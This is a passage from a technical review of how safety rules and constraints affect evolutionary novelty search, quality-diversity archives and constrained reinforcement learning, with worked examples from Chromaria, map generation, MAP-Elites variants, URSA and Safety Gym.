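Soros and colleagues made 50 runs from the same starting creature, changing only the criterion. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days. To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins and counted how many the creatures filled over the whole run. They also counted the separate colour groups in the breeding population every 250 reproductions, where a group is a set of adjacent filled bins.

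| Criterion | Match required | Runs | Bins filled, of 216 | Separate colour groups at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| Moderate | 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| Forgiving | 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| None | – | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

No colour breaks the rule by itself, because a creature of any colour can plant where the ground matches it. The empty bins are therefore collateral loss. Compared with runs without a criterion, this loss is 0% under the forgiving criterion, about 17% under the moderate one and about 76% under the strict one.

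The loss of bins grew faster as the criterion became stricter. Raising the required match from 75% to 87.5% emptied 37.5 bins, or 3 per percentage point, while raising it from 87.5% to 95% emptied another 127.5, or 17 per point. Three settings in one artificial world can't establish a general curve, but they suggest that a small tightening can empty many bins in one range and few in another.

The strict criterion caused such a large loss because it blocked stepping stones. The starting creature was mostly magenta and blue, and the rule allowed little deviation from it. Its descendants planted on ground that looked like them and then became the ground for the next generation, so the available colours hardly changed. A strict criterion is therefore likely to produce results that resemble the seed. Soros and colleagues suggest that a longer run may make up for a criterion that is too strict,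 in which case part of the 76% is delay rather than permanent loss.

In the runs without a criterion, every creature had offspring whatever it did, so nothing preserved useful behaviour. These runs were disordered at first, and crashing into walls became common. In all ten, the whole breeding population eventually lost the ability to ask to plant, although the program would have granted any request, and the world stopped changing. The bin count doesn't show this stagnation, because these runs had already filled all 216 bins, as many as the forgiving runs, which kept changing.

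A constraint helped the search in Chromaria, but this gives only limited support for safety rules. The criterion was the only form of selection in that world, so removing it left none, whereas a novelty search without a criterion still selects for novelty. The criterion also required skill, because a creature had to travel and choose a place. A robot can obey a prohibition such as "never touch a wall" by standing still. Such a rule would probably need a second requirement, such as covering a certain distance, to prevent the same decline.

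Chromaria also provides some evidence that a rule on reproduction makes later failures rarer. In the runs with a criterion, the share of creatures that planted successfully rose steadily and roughly doubled. It must therefore have started at about half or less, which means that at least about half of the creatures were failing early in those runs. On real equipment, those early failures would have caused much of the damage.

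A high pass rate doesn't show that a criterion is lenient. Soros and colleagues observe that many candidates may meet even a very strict criterion because they descend from parents that met it. If 90% of the candidates in a search pass, the criterion may barely restrict the search, or it may have confined the search to close relatives of the seed. Only a measure of variety can distinguish these two cases.

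Many artificial worlds also have an unlabelled minimal criterion. In Polyworld, an older simulation, creatures must survive long enough to mate, and others can kill them for food. Adding a safety rule to such a system makes the existing criterion stricter, and may cause the search to stagnate if the criterion was already strict.

### Counting furnished rooms

*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2020) compares novelty search with and without a minimal criterion on a room-design problem. The program furnishes a room of seven by seven tiles from a stock of 70 objects, and a simulated person then lives in it for 100 time steps. The room's fitness is the sum of the person's six need scores at the end (hunger, energy, hygiene and so on), as a share of the maximum, or zero if the person dies. The search started from a room with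 a bed, a toilet and a fridge. One version had no criterion, and the other two set a room's fitness to zero if it was below a threshold, which was 0.1 in one version and 0.2 in the other. Each version had 20 runs of 100,000 rooms.

The search stored an average of 181 novel rooms without a criterion, and about 65% fewer with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 (63 and 62 rooms). However, the population's average fitness without a criterion was only 0.033, far below either threshold, so many of the 181 rooms may have been unlivable. If fewer than 63 of them met the standard, the search with the criterion found more acceptable rooms. Charity and colleagues report only the total, so the loss of acceptable rooms could be large or nonexistent. The best rooms were about equally good in all three versions.

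Doubling the threshold, however, had almost no effect. The difference was one room, while the standard deviation between runs was 25 to 32 rooms. In Chromaria, a much smaller change in the criterion removed most of the variety. How strict a criterion looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it will hinder the search, and the only reliable way to find out is to do trial runs at several settings.

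### A threshold that rises with the population

A fixed criterion requires a good guess at the right level. In his master's thesis, *Evolution of Self-Organising Behaviours with Novelty Search*, Gomes (2012) tried fixed fitness thresholds of 0.03, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20 on the robots with the shared charger. Only the search with the lowest threshold got started, and it did slightly worse than plain novelty search. No candidate ever passed the other three thresholds, so those searches remained random to the end.

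His alternative, progressive minimal criteria novelty search, begins with a threshold that every candidate meets and raises it as the population improves. In each generation g, the program finds the fitness value v below which a chosen percentage P of the population falls. It then moves the threshold, mc, part of the way towards that value:

mc(g) = mc(g−1) + max(0, (v(g) − mc(g−1)) × S)

Candidates with a fitness of at least mc(g) keep their novelty score, and all others score zero. The setting S, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the threshold rises. In the main experiments, P was 50%, which makes v the median fitness, and S was 0.25. If the threshold is 0.20 and the median is 0.40, the threshold rises by a quarter of the 0.20 gap, to 0.25. If the median then drops to 0.10, the threshold stays at 0.25, because the maximum in the formula is never below zero and so the threshold can't fall.

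Gomes and colleagues tested the method on the charger task, with 30 runs for each approach they compared. Five robots start with full batteries in a square arena three metres wide, and a charger in the centre can hold one robot at a time. Fitness depends mainly on how many robots survive, with a small bonus for stored energy. Selection for fitness alone came close to the maximum fitness in 10 runs, but in another 10 it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive.

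The benefit of the rising threshold depended on what the program recorded about each behaviour. When it recorded only the number of survivors and their average energy, plain novelty search already kept four or five robots alive, and the threshold brought no significant improvement. When it also recorded speed and distance from the charger, plain novelty search mostly explored new ways of moving around in which at most one robot survived. The rising threshold directed the search back to behaviours with more survivors and significantly raised the best fitness. In the thesis, which used shorter runs, the best controllers from plain novelty search kept three robots alive, while those evolved with the rising threshold kept four or five alive.

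In this task, the search with the threshold found the same broad range of behaviours as plain novelty search but spent less time on the poor ones. In another task, where robots had to gather in one place, Gomes found that the search with the threshold did not visit one region that plain novelty search had explored. That region contained only behaviours with very low fitness, so missing it did not matter for his purposes.

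The strictness of the criterion mattered here too. With P at 75%, the charger search got stuck in a narrow part of the behaviour space. In the gathering task, 75% worked as well as 50%, and 25% worked worse than either. In a later paper, *PMCNS*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014) reported that the method did better than selection for fitness, plain novelty search, and a weighted sum of fitness and novelty.

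As a safety rule, though, this kind of threshold has a serious weakness: it follows the current population, while an acceptable level of harm does not depend on how that population behaves. At the start, when candidates behave worst, everything passes. While the threshold is catching up with the median, at least half the population passes, however dangerous it is. Harmful controllers can also score high enough on fitness to pass. In one solution that the fitness search settled on, a single robot occupied the charger until the end while the other four ran out of power. One survivor out of five contributes 0.18 to the fitness score, so this controller may reproduce as long as the threshold is no higher than that. A controller that loses one robot gets 0.72 from its four survivors and can keep reproducing for much longer.

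The threshold can also rise too far. Once every candidate is safe enough, raising it further excludes acceptable candidates without protecting anyone. An experimenter could prevent this by measuring harm separately from fitness and stopping the increase at a fixed limit. The rising threshold would then let the search start without a seed in a simulator, and the fixed limit would determine what may run on a real machine.

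The method also leaves the rule for entering the archive unchanged, so a candidate that fails the threshold is still added, with its real behaviour, if it is novel enough. Behaviours that resemble these failures then score as less novel. But because the archive includes failed designs, anyone who takes results from it has to check them against the threshold again.

### Minimal criteria for evolving language models

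In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) dropped the novelty score and the archive. They evolved mazes together with the agents that navigate them, and each population had its own minimal criterion. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, apply this idea to language models. Their system, AC/DC, developed at Sakana AI, makes each new model by merging the parameters of two parents and adding random changes, while a larger language model writes new tasks for the population to solve. Each new model must pass a "gibberish filter". It answers three randomly chosen tasks, and the program discards it if another language model judges its answers incoherent. Tasks have a criterion too. If no model can solve a task, the program replaces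 it with its parent task.

The gibberish filter improved the results. Dai and colleagues measured the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a small selected group answered correctly. Removing the filter lowered this share by 2.46 percentage points for a group of three models, the largest drop from removing any single component, and by 1.18 points for a group of eight. As in the open maze, the criterion removed candidates that were useless for the task, since a model that writes gibberish can't answer questions. A filter against dangerous answers might lower the share, because a model that fails it may be the only one that can answer some of the chemistry questions.

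Both of these criteria check competence, as does the rule in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a coding agent must still be able to edit code. A model that wrote fluent instructions for a crime would pass the gibberish filter. AC/DC also has a hidden criterion of the kind Soros and colleagues warn about. It limits answers to 512 tokens (pieces of words) during the search, and Dai and colleagues observe that this favours models that answer concisely, although none of the filters checks length.

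The filter could easily check answers for harm instead of coherence, but three answers are far too few to detect a rare fault. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time would complete three random tasks without giving one about 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). To catch it with 95% probability, the filter would need about 300 answers from every new model, and the tasks would have to include some that elicit harmful answers.

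## Handling candidates that break the rule

Any search that makes random changes will produce some candidates that break its rule. The program can discard them, lower their scores, repair them, or keep them and breed from them. Minimal criteria novelty search in effect discards them, since a candidate that breaks the rule scores zero and has no offspring. The other treatments exist because such a candidate may be only a few changes away from a good one that obeys the rule.

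### Discarding, penalising and repairing

Discarding candidates that break the rule is the simplest approach and is still common. *X-evolve* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes programs with adjustable parts, and its database excludes programs that are invalid or run too long. Discarding does little harm when failures are rare, but when they are common, the search loses stepping stones, the candidates that could have led to better ones. For example, if a robot design has nine good parts and one bad one, it fails the test and the search can't build on the good parts.

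The loss is worst when the permitted designs form separate regions. Suppose a design is a single number from 0 to 100, the rule permits only 0 to 20 and 60 to 80, and a mutation changes the number by at most 10. A search that starts at 15 and discards candidates that break the rule can explore everything up to 20 but will never reach 60. If it keeps those candidates as parents, it can reach 60 from 20 by passing through 30, 40 and 50, which all break the rule. Mutations of up to 40 would also cross the gap, because a parent at 20 could have a child at 60. A crossover that produces a number between those of its two parents can't cross it, because parents at or below 20 only have children at or below 20.

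In real problems, nobody knows in advance where the permitted regions are. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), in *Constrained Novelty Search*, note that the permitted space may be fragmented and much smaller than the forbidden space, and that the best permitted design often lies at the border between them, like a cheap machine part that only just meets its safety threshold. This is a reason to search on both sides of the border, but a small measurement error there could pass a part that is actually unsafe.

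A penalty lowers the score of a failing candidate, either by a fixed amount or by an amount that grows with the violation. The size of the penalty is hard to choose. If a robot has a fitness of 6 and exceeds a speed limit by 0.2 metres per second, a penalty of 5 points per metre per second leaves it with 5, and it will probably breed. A penalty of 50 points per metre per second leaves it with −4, which amounts to discarding it.

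Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013) explain in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* why penalties are especially ill-suited to novelty search. A novelty score is an average of distances between pairs of candidates, so it is unclear whether a penalty should lower a failing candidate's own score or its distances to permitted candidates. These distances matter because a permitted candidate with many failing candidates close to it would get a low novelty score, even if it were the only permitted candidate of its kind.

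Repair changes a failing candidate until it passes. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) use it on floor plans in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity*. Each mutation damages the plan at random, for instance by deleting a room. A script then adds missing rooms, rejoins rooms that have come apart, extends rooms towards the neighbours they should touch, corrects their areas and puts back missing doors and windows. The program evaluates the plan only after these repairs, so the same approach could stop a dangerous candidate from running on a physical machine. But somebody has to know how to fix the fault, and Liapis and colleagues observed in 2015 that writing a repair procedure is often as hard as solving the original problem. The floor plan script also makes failures less frequent but does not eliminate them.

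A language model can attempt a repair without a script if it receives a description of what went wrong. In *SceneDesigner3D* (2026), an AI agent rearranges the objects in a three-dimensional room, and a planner checks whether each object could physically move from its old place to its new one. The agent that modifies a layout receives a list of the blocked objects. Blocked objects don't lower a layout's score, though, so a layout can stay in the archive even if nobody could move the objects into it.

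### Keeping failures in a population of their own

In 2008, Kimbrough and colleagues published the feasible-infeasible two-population algorithm (FI-2Pop), which keeps candidates that break any constraint without letting them compete with those that meet them all. It puts the two groups in separate populations, and candidates breed only within their own. The algorithm tests each child and places it according to its own result, regardless of which population its parents came from.

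Candidates in the permitted population compete on quality, such as the speed of a robot, while those in the failing population compete only on how close they are to meeting the constraints. In the islands example, the child at 30 would lose to one at 22 in the failing population, because 22 is nearer to the permitted range. A candidate at 50 would score the same as the one at 30, since each is 10 away from an island, and children of the candidate at 50 could land on the far island.

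Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, give the main argument for this arrangement, which is that the algorithm can reach permitted solutions through forbidden ones when the shape of the permitted region leaves no other route. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019), which uses the algorithm to make game scenes, describes movement in the other direction. Permitted candidates sometimes break a constraint as they improve, and the score in the other population then pushes their descendants back towards the permitted region.

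Liapis and colleagues adapted the algorithm to novelty search in two versions. Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) selects permitted candidates for novelty and failing ones for closeness to the permitted region. Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) selects for novelty in both populations and keeps a separate archive for each. The program compares candidates only with others in the same population, so it doesn't have to measure distances between permitted and failing ones.

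FINS needs a graded measure of failure. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, give one for drawings of spaceships, which must fill at least half the width and half the height of the image and have no detached pixels:

closeness = 1 − ⅓ × [max(0, 1 − 2w/W) + max(0, 1 − 2h/H) + Aₛ/A]

In this formula, w and h are the ship's width and height, W and H are the image's width and height, A is the number of pixels in the drawing, and Aₛ is the number in detached pieces. A ship that fills a quarter of the image's width and enough of its height, with 10% of its pixels detached, scores 1 − ⅓ × (0.5 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.8. Widening the ship to half the image's width raises the score to about 0.97, and attaching the loose pieces raises it to 1. The formula weights the three faults equally, which is harmless for a drawing, but in a safety rule equal weights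 would put a serious fault and a trivial one at the same distance from acceptable.

FI2NS needs only a pass-or-fail test. It spreads failed candidates out, so some may reach a distant feasible region by chance, whereas FINS moves them towards the nearest feasible border and so tends to return them to a region the search may already have found.

Both versions include a rule that Liapis and colleagues call the offspring boost. If the permitted population is the smaller one, its members still produce half of all the children. For example, if 5 of 100 candidates were permitted, they would have 50 children instead of 5.

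### The map experiments

Liapis and colleagues compared the methods on maps for strategy games. A map is a grid of open tiles, blocked tiles, player bases and resources, and it is feasible if open paths connect every base to every other base and to every resource. The difference between two maps is the share of tiles that don't match. FINS measures failure by adding up the blocked connections. For example, a map with two bases and four resources has eight paths from a base to a resource. If one resource is walled off from both bases, two of the eight are blocked and the map scores 0.25. A feasible map scores 0.

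The experiments used three map sizes to vary how hard the constraint was to meet. Of a million random maps, 30,000 were feasible at the small size (8 by 8 tiles), 852 at the medium size (12 by 12) and only 10 at the large size (16 by 16). Each method had 50 runs per setting, with a total population of 100 over 100 generations. The table gives the results when nearly all variation came from crossover. Diversity is the average difference between the feasible maps in the final population.

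| Treatment of infeasible maps | Diversity, small maps | Diversity, medium maps | Diversity, large maps | Runs that found a feasible large map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint on the search | 0.523 | 0.192 | 0.000 | 34 of 50 |
| Discard (minimal criteria) | 0.402 | 0.299 | 0.176 | 7 of 50 |
| Move towards feasibility (FINS) | 0.467 | 0.418 | 0.361 | 50 of 50 |
| Search for novelty (FI2NS) | 0.523 | 0.481 | 0.293 | 30 of 50 |

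On small maps, discarding infeasible maps gave 23% less diversity than unconstrained search or FI2NS. On large maps, it usually failed to start, because the search is random until it finds a feasible map. About 10 in a million random maps are feasible, so a run of about 10,000 maps has roughly a 10% chance of finding one. Discarding found one in 7 of 50 runs (14%), about as often as random guessing would.

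FINS found a feasible large map in every run, after 8.5 generations on average, because it used the number of blocked paths to identify which infeasible maps were nearly feasible. FI2NS took about 60 generations in the 30 runs where it succeeded. The unconstrained search often found a feasible map and then lost it a generation later, because its score didn't distinguish feasible maps from infeasible ones.

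These figures depend heavily on how the program produced new maps. When Liapis and colleagues used mutation alone, every method found feasible maps in all 50 runs at every size, and the gap in diversity almost closed. On small maps, diversity was 0.577 with discarding and 0.607 with FI2NS. On large maps, it was 0.540 with discarding, 0.544 with FINS and 0.523 with FI2NS. Discarding also left about twice as many feasible maps as either two-population method (32 against 16 and 15 on large maps). Keeping the failed maps brought almost no benefit, except that FINS found its first feasible large map after about 6 generations instead of 20.

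Liapis and colleagues suggest an explanation that matches the islands example. Crossover recombines parts of existing maps and so stays within the range the starting population covers, while mutation can leave that range. They also warn that their measure favours mutation because it counts changed tiles, which mutation produces. A measure based on how the maps play might show a smaller advantage.

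The diversity score is also a weak measure of collateral loss, because removing near-copies can raise the average distance between maps. On small maps with crossover, the final population held 97 feasible maps when the search discarded failures, 49 under FI2NS and 15 when the search was unconstrained. As Liapis and colleagues acknowledge, the score leaves out the archive and earlier generations. The final maps were more alike when the search discarded failures, but the score doesn't measure how many kinds of map the search missed.

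Starting with a known feasible map makes the search somewhat easier. On large maps with crossover, adding one handmade feasible map to the first population raised discarding from 0.176 to 0.274 and FI2NS from 0.293 to 0.431, while FINS stayed at about 0.36. FINS is therefore the best choice of the three when no feasible map is known, and FI2NS is best when one is available. With the same handmade map but mutation alone, discarding again did about as well as FINS or FI2NS (0.490, against 0.472 and 0.467).

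The benefit of keeping failures also depended on population size. Discarding them was significantly less diverse than FINS in 28 of the 42 settings that Liapis and colleagues tried, and less diverse than FI2NS in 28. Most of the exceptions came from populations of 20 or 50. With 20 candidates and mutation alone, discarding was the most diverse, because dividing so few candidates between two populations left neither with enough to search well. Failures do the most damage in searches on physical robots, which can run only a few tests and may have to use populations of about that size, so the case for keeping failures is weakest for those searches.

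### Archives with room for failures

A quality-diversity archive can keep candidates that fail a constraint alongside those that pass. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this in *Talakat* by combining the two-population algorithm with MAP-Elites, and they called the result constrained MAP-Elites. Each cell holds a feasible and an infeasible population, with room for 50 candidates in total. A new candidate goes to the cell that matches its features and joins the population that matches its test result. When a cell overflows, the program removes the worst candidates, starting with the infeasible ones.

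Khalifa and colleagues used constrained MAP-Elites to design levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player has to dodge a very large number of projectiles. Plain MAP-Elites had given poor results. The levels contain spawners, invisible objects that fire bullets or create more spawners, and a badly written level could create millions of them in a fraction of a second and slow the search down. The researchers therefore required the number of spawners to stay under a fixed maximum, and at least 10 bullets to be on the screen for more than half of the time. The second constraint stops the search from filling the grid with empty levels that anyone could survive.

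The limit on spawners resembles a safety rule because breaking it harms the system that runs the test. But the score for infeasible levels does little to enforce the limit, because it doesn't count spawners. It multiplies how long a simulated player survives by the share of time that bullets are on the screen. A level with far too many spawners can therefore rank high among the infeasible levels and breed.

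The grid had 1,331 cells, defined by three features with 11 values each (how much the player has to move, how close the bullets come and how much of the screen they cover). Khalifa and colleagues ran the search nine times for 24 hours each, with simulated players of different dexterity and planning ability. The search found more levels that the simulated player could survive as time went on, and runs with more dexterous players found more levels that demanded a lot of movement. One of the nine runs produced far fewer good levels than the rest, for unknown reasons. Khalifa and colleagues did not compare the constrained version with the plain one, so the experiment shows that the method can produce varied, playable levels but not how much variety the infeasible populations added.

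Later versions keep feasible and infeasible candidates completely separate. Sfikas and colleagues describe FI-MAP-Elites, which has a grid for each kind and takes parents from the two grids in turn. In the design tool they describe, a feasible floor plan must meet seven conditions, one of which is that all interior passages are at least half a metre wide. Each cell in the infeasible grid keeps the plan that comes closest to meeting them. Users see only plans from the feasible grid. Infeasible candidates last longer than in *Talakat*, because feasible ones never replace them. Half of the parents are always infeasible, however many feasible plans the search has found.

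Gallotta and colleagues changed the criterion for keeping infeasible candidates. They tried to measure each candidate's value as a stepping stone directly, by training a neural network to predict the average fitness of its feasible children multiplied by the fraction of its children that are feasible. If 40% of a parent's children are feasible and their average fitness is 2.5, the parent scores 1.0. A parent whose feasible children average 3.0 but make up only 10% of the total scores 0.3.

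Gallotta and colleagues tested the new score on designing spaceships for the game *Space Engineers*, with 20 runs of each method. In the ordinary two-population algorithm, it raised the best fitness from 2.89 to 2.97. In constrained MAP-Elites, it made little difference until they also had the program choose parents from the fittest cells. The average fitness then rose from 1.29 to 1.88, but the share of the grid that the search filled fell from 6.2% to 4.3%. Switching between ways of choosing parents brought that share back to 6.0%, with an average fitness of 1.38.

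They note that their score does not account for how many constraints a candidate breaks. This matters little for spaceships in a game, but under a safety rule, an extremely dangerous candidate could often be selected as a parent because its offspring are excellent.

A search can also test fewer rule-breaking candidates by running fewer tests overall. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (2023) fits a statistical model to the simulations already done and uses it to choose the next ones. On a set of mathematical problems and two aerospace designs, the method reduced computing time by up to a factor of 100 compared with ordinary quality-diversity search. The aim was to save computing time rather than prevent violations, but a search that runs a hundredth of the simulations should also run far fewer that break the rules.

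### Making the violations the axes of the grid

Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, arranged the archive by how badly candidates break each constraint. Each constraint is one axis of the grid, divided into five bins by the size of the violation: none, up to 0.0001, up to 0.01, up to 1, and more than 1. Each cell keeps the best-performing candidate with that combination of violations. With two constraints that set upper limits, the grid has 25 cells. One holds the best candidate that satisfies both constraints, and the other 24 hold candidates that break at least one.

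The map shows how much a rule limits performance. If the best bridge that obeys a weight limit needs 100 tonnes of steel and the best one that exceeds the limit by 1% needs 70, an engineer may ask whether the limit could be relaxed. Fioravanzo and Iacca were considering such soft limits, where a small violation may be acceptable in exchange for better performance.

The method did poorly at finding feasible solutions. The tests covered 18 standard mathematical problems, with 25 runs each. In the version with 10 variables and small mutations, the method found a feasible solution in every run for five problems, in some runs for another five, and in none for the remaining eight. Specialised algorithms solve nearly all 18 every time. Most of the difficult problems required some quantity to equal an exact value, which random changes rarely achieve.

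Fioravanzo and Iacca suspect that the search spends too long on candidates that break the rules, and the cell counts support them. The program picks parents at random from the filled cells, so once all 25 cells are full, an average of 24 out of 25 parents are rule-breakers. With four constraints the grid has 625 cells, and the share of permitted parents is even smaller.

The violation grid is the most hazardous of the archives when the constraint is a hard safety limit. FI-MAP-Elites keeps the candidate of each kind that breaks the constraint least, while the violation grid keeps the best-performing candidate at every level of violation, including the worst. If performance measures how strongly a compound acts on the body and the constraint is a toxicity limit, the last row of the grid lists the most potent of the most toxic compounds.

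### Physical constraints in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on real machines has mostly kept failures out of the archive. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of MAP-Elites to arrange objects on a table so that a robot arm could tell early which one its human operator was reaching for. Objects had to be at least 12 centimetres apart and outside a 15-centimetre radius around the arm's starting position. The program can check these distances from the layout alone, before anything moves, so discarding a bad layout takes almost no computation and harms nobody. In simulation, with eight objects to choose from, the best layout raised the share of correct guesses from 25% to 54%. The random layouts in the comparison met the same limits, so the experiment doesn't measure how much variety the limits removed.

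*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* similarly protects its robot by restricting the movements that the search can try. Each candidate consists of a starting pose within a 20-centimetre cube around the object, followed by one straight motion with the gripper at a constant angle. The designers chose the ranges partly to avoid movements likely to cause collisions. This leaves fewer failures to handle, but the robot cannot discover skills that need a curved path.

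It is harder to tell from a walking robot's design whether the robot will fall. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a four-legged robot learn varied ways of walking from five hours of its own movement, without first training in a simulator. Their system, URSA, uses reinforcement learning and keeps a repertoire of up to 4,096 skills. The researchers defined by hand which states count as safe, mainly those in which the robot is upright.

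URSA treats an unsafe state in three ways. It never adds the state to the repertoire, so the robot doesn't later practise lying on its back as a skill. It does save the state in the data it uses to learn to predict the results of actions, because a model trained without examples of falls can't predict them. This is sensible for falls, since a record of one is harmless. URSA also trains the controller to keep the predicted total cost of each skill at or below zero, where unsafe states have a positive cost.

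This protection has two limits. The robot has to reach an unsafe state before URSA can record it, so the method requires some falls. The rule on total cost also lets safe moments offset unsafe ones if safe moments can have negative values. For example, if each safe moment counts as −1 and each moment on the floor counts as +5, ten safe moments and two on the floor add up to zero.

In simulation, URSA's skills covered about four times as wide a range of joint positions as those of two comparison methods. They also helped the robot keep walking after damage, outperforming the alternatives in 5 of 9 simulated cases and 3 of 5 real ones. The main comparisons didn't measure how often the robot fell while learning. Neither comparison method was URSA without its safety rule, so it is unknown how many skills were lost because of the rule. A person still had to carry the robot back whenever it left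 its training area.

### When a stored failure is itself dangerous

Two-population methods recover variety by generating, testing and storing candidates that break the rule. In the experiments on small maps with crossover, FI2NS raised diversity from 0.402 to 0.523 compared with a search that discarded failures, but the number of infeasible maps in the final population of 100 rose from about 3 to about 51. An unplayable map wastes only a fraction of a second of computing time. Few laboratories would accept so many more failures for that gain in diversity if each one were a robot's fall or a toxic compound that somebody had to synthesise.

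Liapis and colleagues suggest applying their methods to walking robots. Current searches give a controller a score of zero if the robot's body drops below a certain height. FINS could instead reward robots that fall later than others or that get up again. This is a good idea in a simulator, because a fall there breaks nothing and a controller stored in an archive can't make a robot fall until someone runs it.

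Simulation doesn't make a search safe when the designs themselves are dangerous. A search for new medicines might reject compounds above a toxicity limit and test everything by calculation, so that no one is exposed during the search. But FI2NS would reward compounds in the failing population for being unlike the toxic compounds already found, and would therefore build up a varied collection of poisons. That information is hazardous as soon as the program records it.

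How the program scores its failures determines how severe the violations in that collection can get. FINS and FI-MAP-Elites favour failures that are close to passing, which tends to keep the violations mild. FI2NS and the scoring method of Gallotta and colleagues place no limit on severity, and the violation grid is designed to keep the whole range. A search that must keep failures could also set an outer limit and delete any candidate that breaks the rule by more than a small amount. In the islands example, an outer limit of 5 would keep candidates up to 25. The search could then explore the border at 20 thoroughly but could no longer cross to 60, because it would have to pass through 30, 40 and 50.

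Deleting the infeasible archive at the end of a run is worth doing, but it is only a partial remedy. Anyone with access to the computer could have copied the archive first. Someone may also be able to recreate a forbidden design from the feasible results, since many of them will be children or grandchildren of failures and so only one or two mutations away. This risk is greatest for FINS, which gathers its failures along the border and so tends to produce permitted designs just inside it.

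The map experiments also suggest ways to get some of the variety without keeping failures. Discarding infeasible maps and using mutation alone reached a diversity of 0.577 on small maps, more than FI2NS achieved with crossover, and the final population contained about 22 infeasible maps instead of 51. That is still seven times as many as discarding with crossover, because larger random changes break the rule more often. Starting from a known permitted example also helped. The search could be extended to start from examples in several separate permitted regions, so that it wouldn't have to cross the forbidden space between them. This would work only for regions that are already known, and open-ended search is attractive because it might find others.

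## Giving a learning agent a budget for harm

A reinforcement learning agent has a single policy instead of a population of candidates to sort into permitted and failing ones. Researchers therefore usually limit the total harm the policy may do in an episode (one run from start to finish), much as URSA limited the total cost of each walking skill. Within that budget, the agent can do whatever brings the most reward.

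### Rewards, costs and a limit

The mathematical model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the environment returns two numbers, a reward r and a cost c. The cost is often 1 if something unsafe has just happened and 0 otherwise. Training then has to solve this problem:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many episodes, T is the number of steps in an episode, and d is the limit on average cost. For an agent that explores without a task, r is the intrinsic reward, so the agent looks for as much novelty as it can get without exceeding that limit.

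Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this model as the standard one for safe exploration. The older method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, and the size of the penalty is as hard to choose as it is in an evolutionary search. A limit lets the designer state the desired level of safety directly. It can also stay the same when the task changes, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

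Both arguments are stronger in open-ended search because the tasks and the novelty bonus keep changing. A penalty that outweighs the bonus in a familiar corridor may be too small at the top of an unfamiliar staircase.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under such a limit puts a price λ on each unit of cost. Let R(π) be the average reward of a policy π per episode and C(π) its average cost. The method works with this quantity:

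L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose that, for each policy, an opponent chooses the λ that minimizes L. If the policy's cost is above d, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the cost is below d, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

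In practice, the program alternates between two small steps. It adjusts the policy to raise R − λC, and then it adjusts λ. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), so a step downhill gives:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose d is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. Crossing a hazardous patch of floor earns the robot 0.65 more intrinsic reward than going round it, but adds one unit of cost.

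| Update | Measured cost per episode | Change in λ | New λ | Net gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | +0.50 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 45 | +0.20 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 15 | −0.10 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

After the second update, crossing is no longer worthwhile, and the cost drops below the limit. The penalty then falls, and crossing becomes worthwhile again. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) cites this cycle as one reason the cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training.

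Constrained policy optimisation (2017) calculates the penalty from scratch at each update instead of carrying λ over. It considers only small changes to the policy and picks one that raises the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If the estimates were accurate, the agent would stay close to the limit or below it throughout training.

### What the budget permits

Many benchmarks set d at 25. An agent that meets this limit exactly in each of 10,000 training episodes accumulates 250,000 units of cost. That total is harmless if a unit is one simulated time step in a marked zone, but if a unit is a collision, it would destroy many robots, since a few hundred collisions were enough to threaten the gearboxes of the arm described earlier.

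The real total is often higher, because λ rises only after the program has measured a cost above the limit. If the cost averages 75 over the first 2,000 episodes and 25 over the other 8,000, the total is 350,000, even though the final policy meets the limit.

Ray and colleagues measured this by recording the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. They tested the algorithms in Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the aim as algorithms that are "safe even while learning".

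Averaged over 18 tasks, agents trained with two Lagrangian methods finished with about 2% or 3% of an unconstrained agent's excess harm over the limit. They earned only 24% and 33% of its reward, and over the whole of training they still caused harm at about a quarter of its rate. Constrained policy optimisation kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess, which surprised Ray and colleagues. Its guarantee depends on estimates that evidently weren't good enough in these worlds.

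### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

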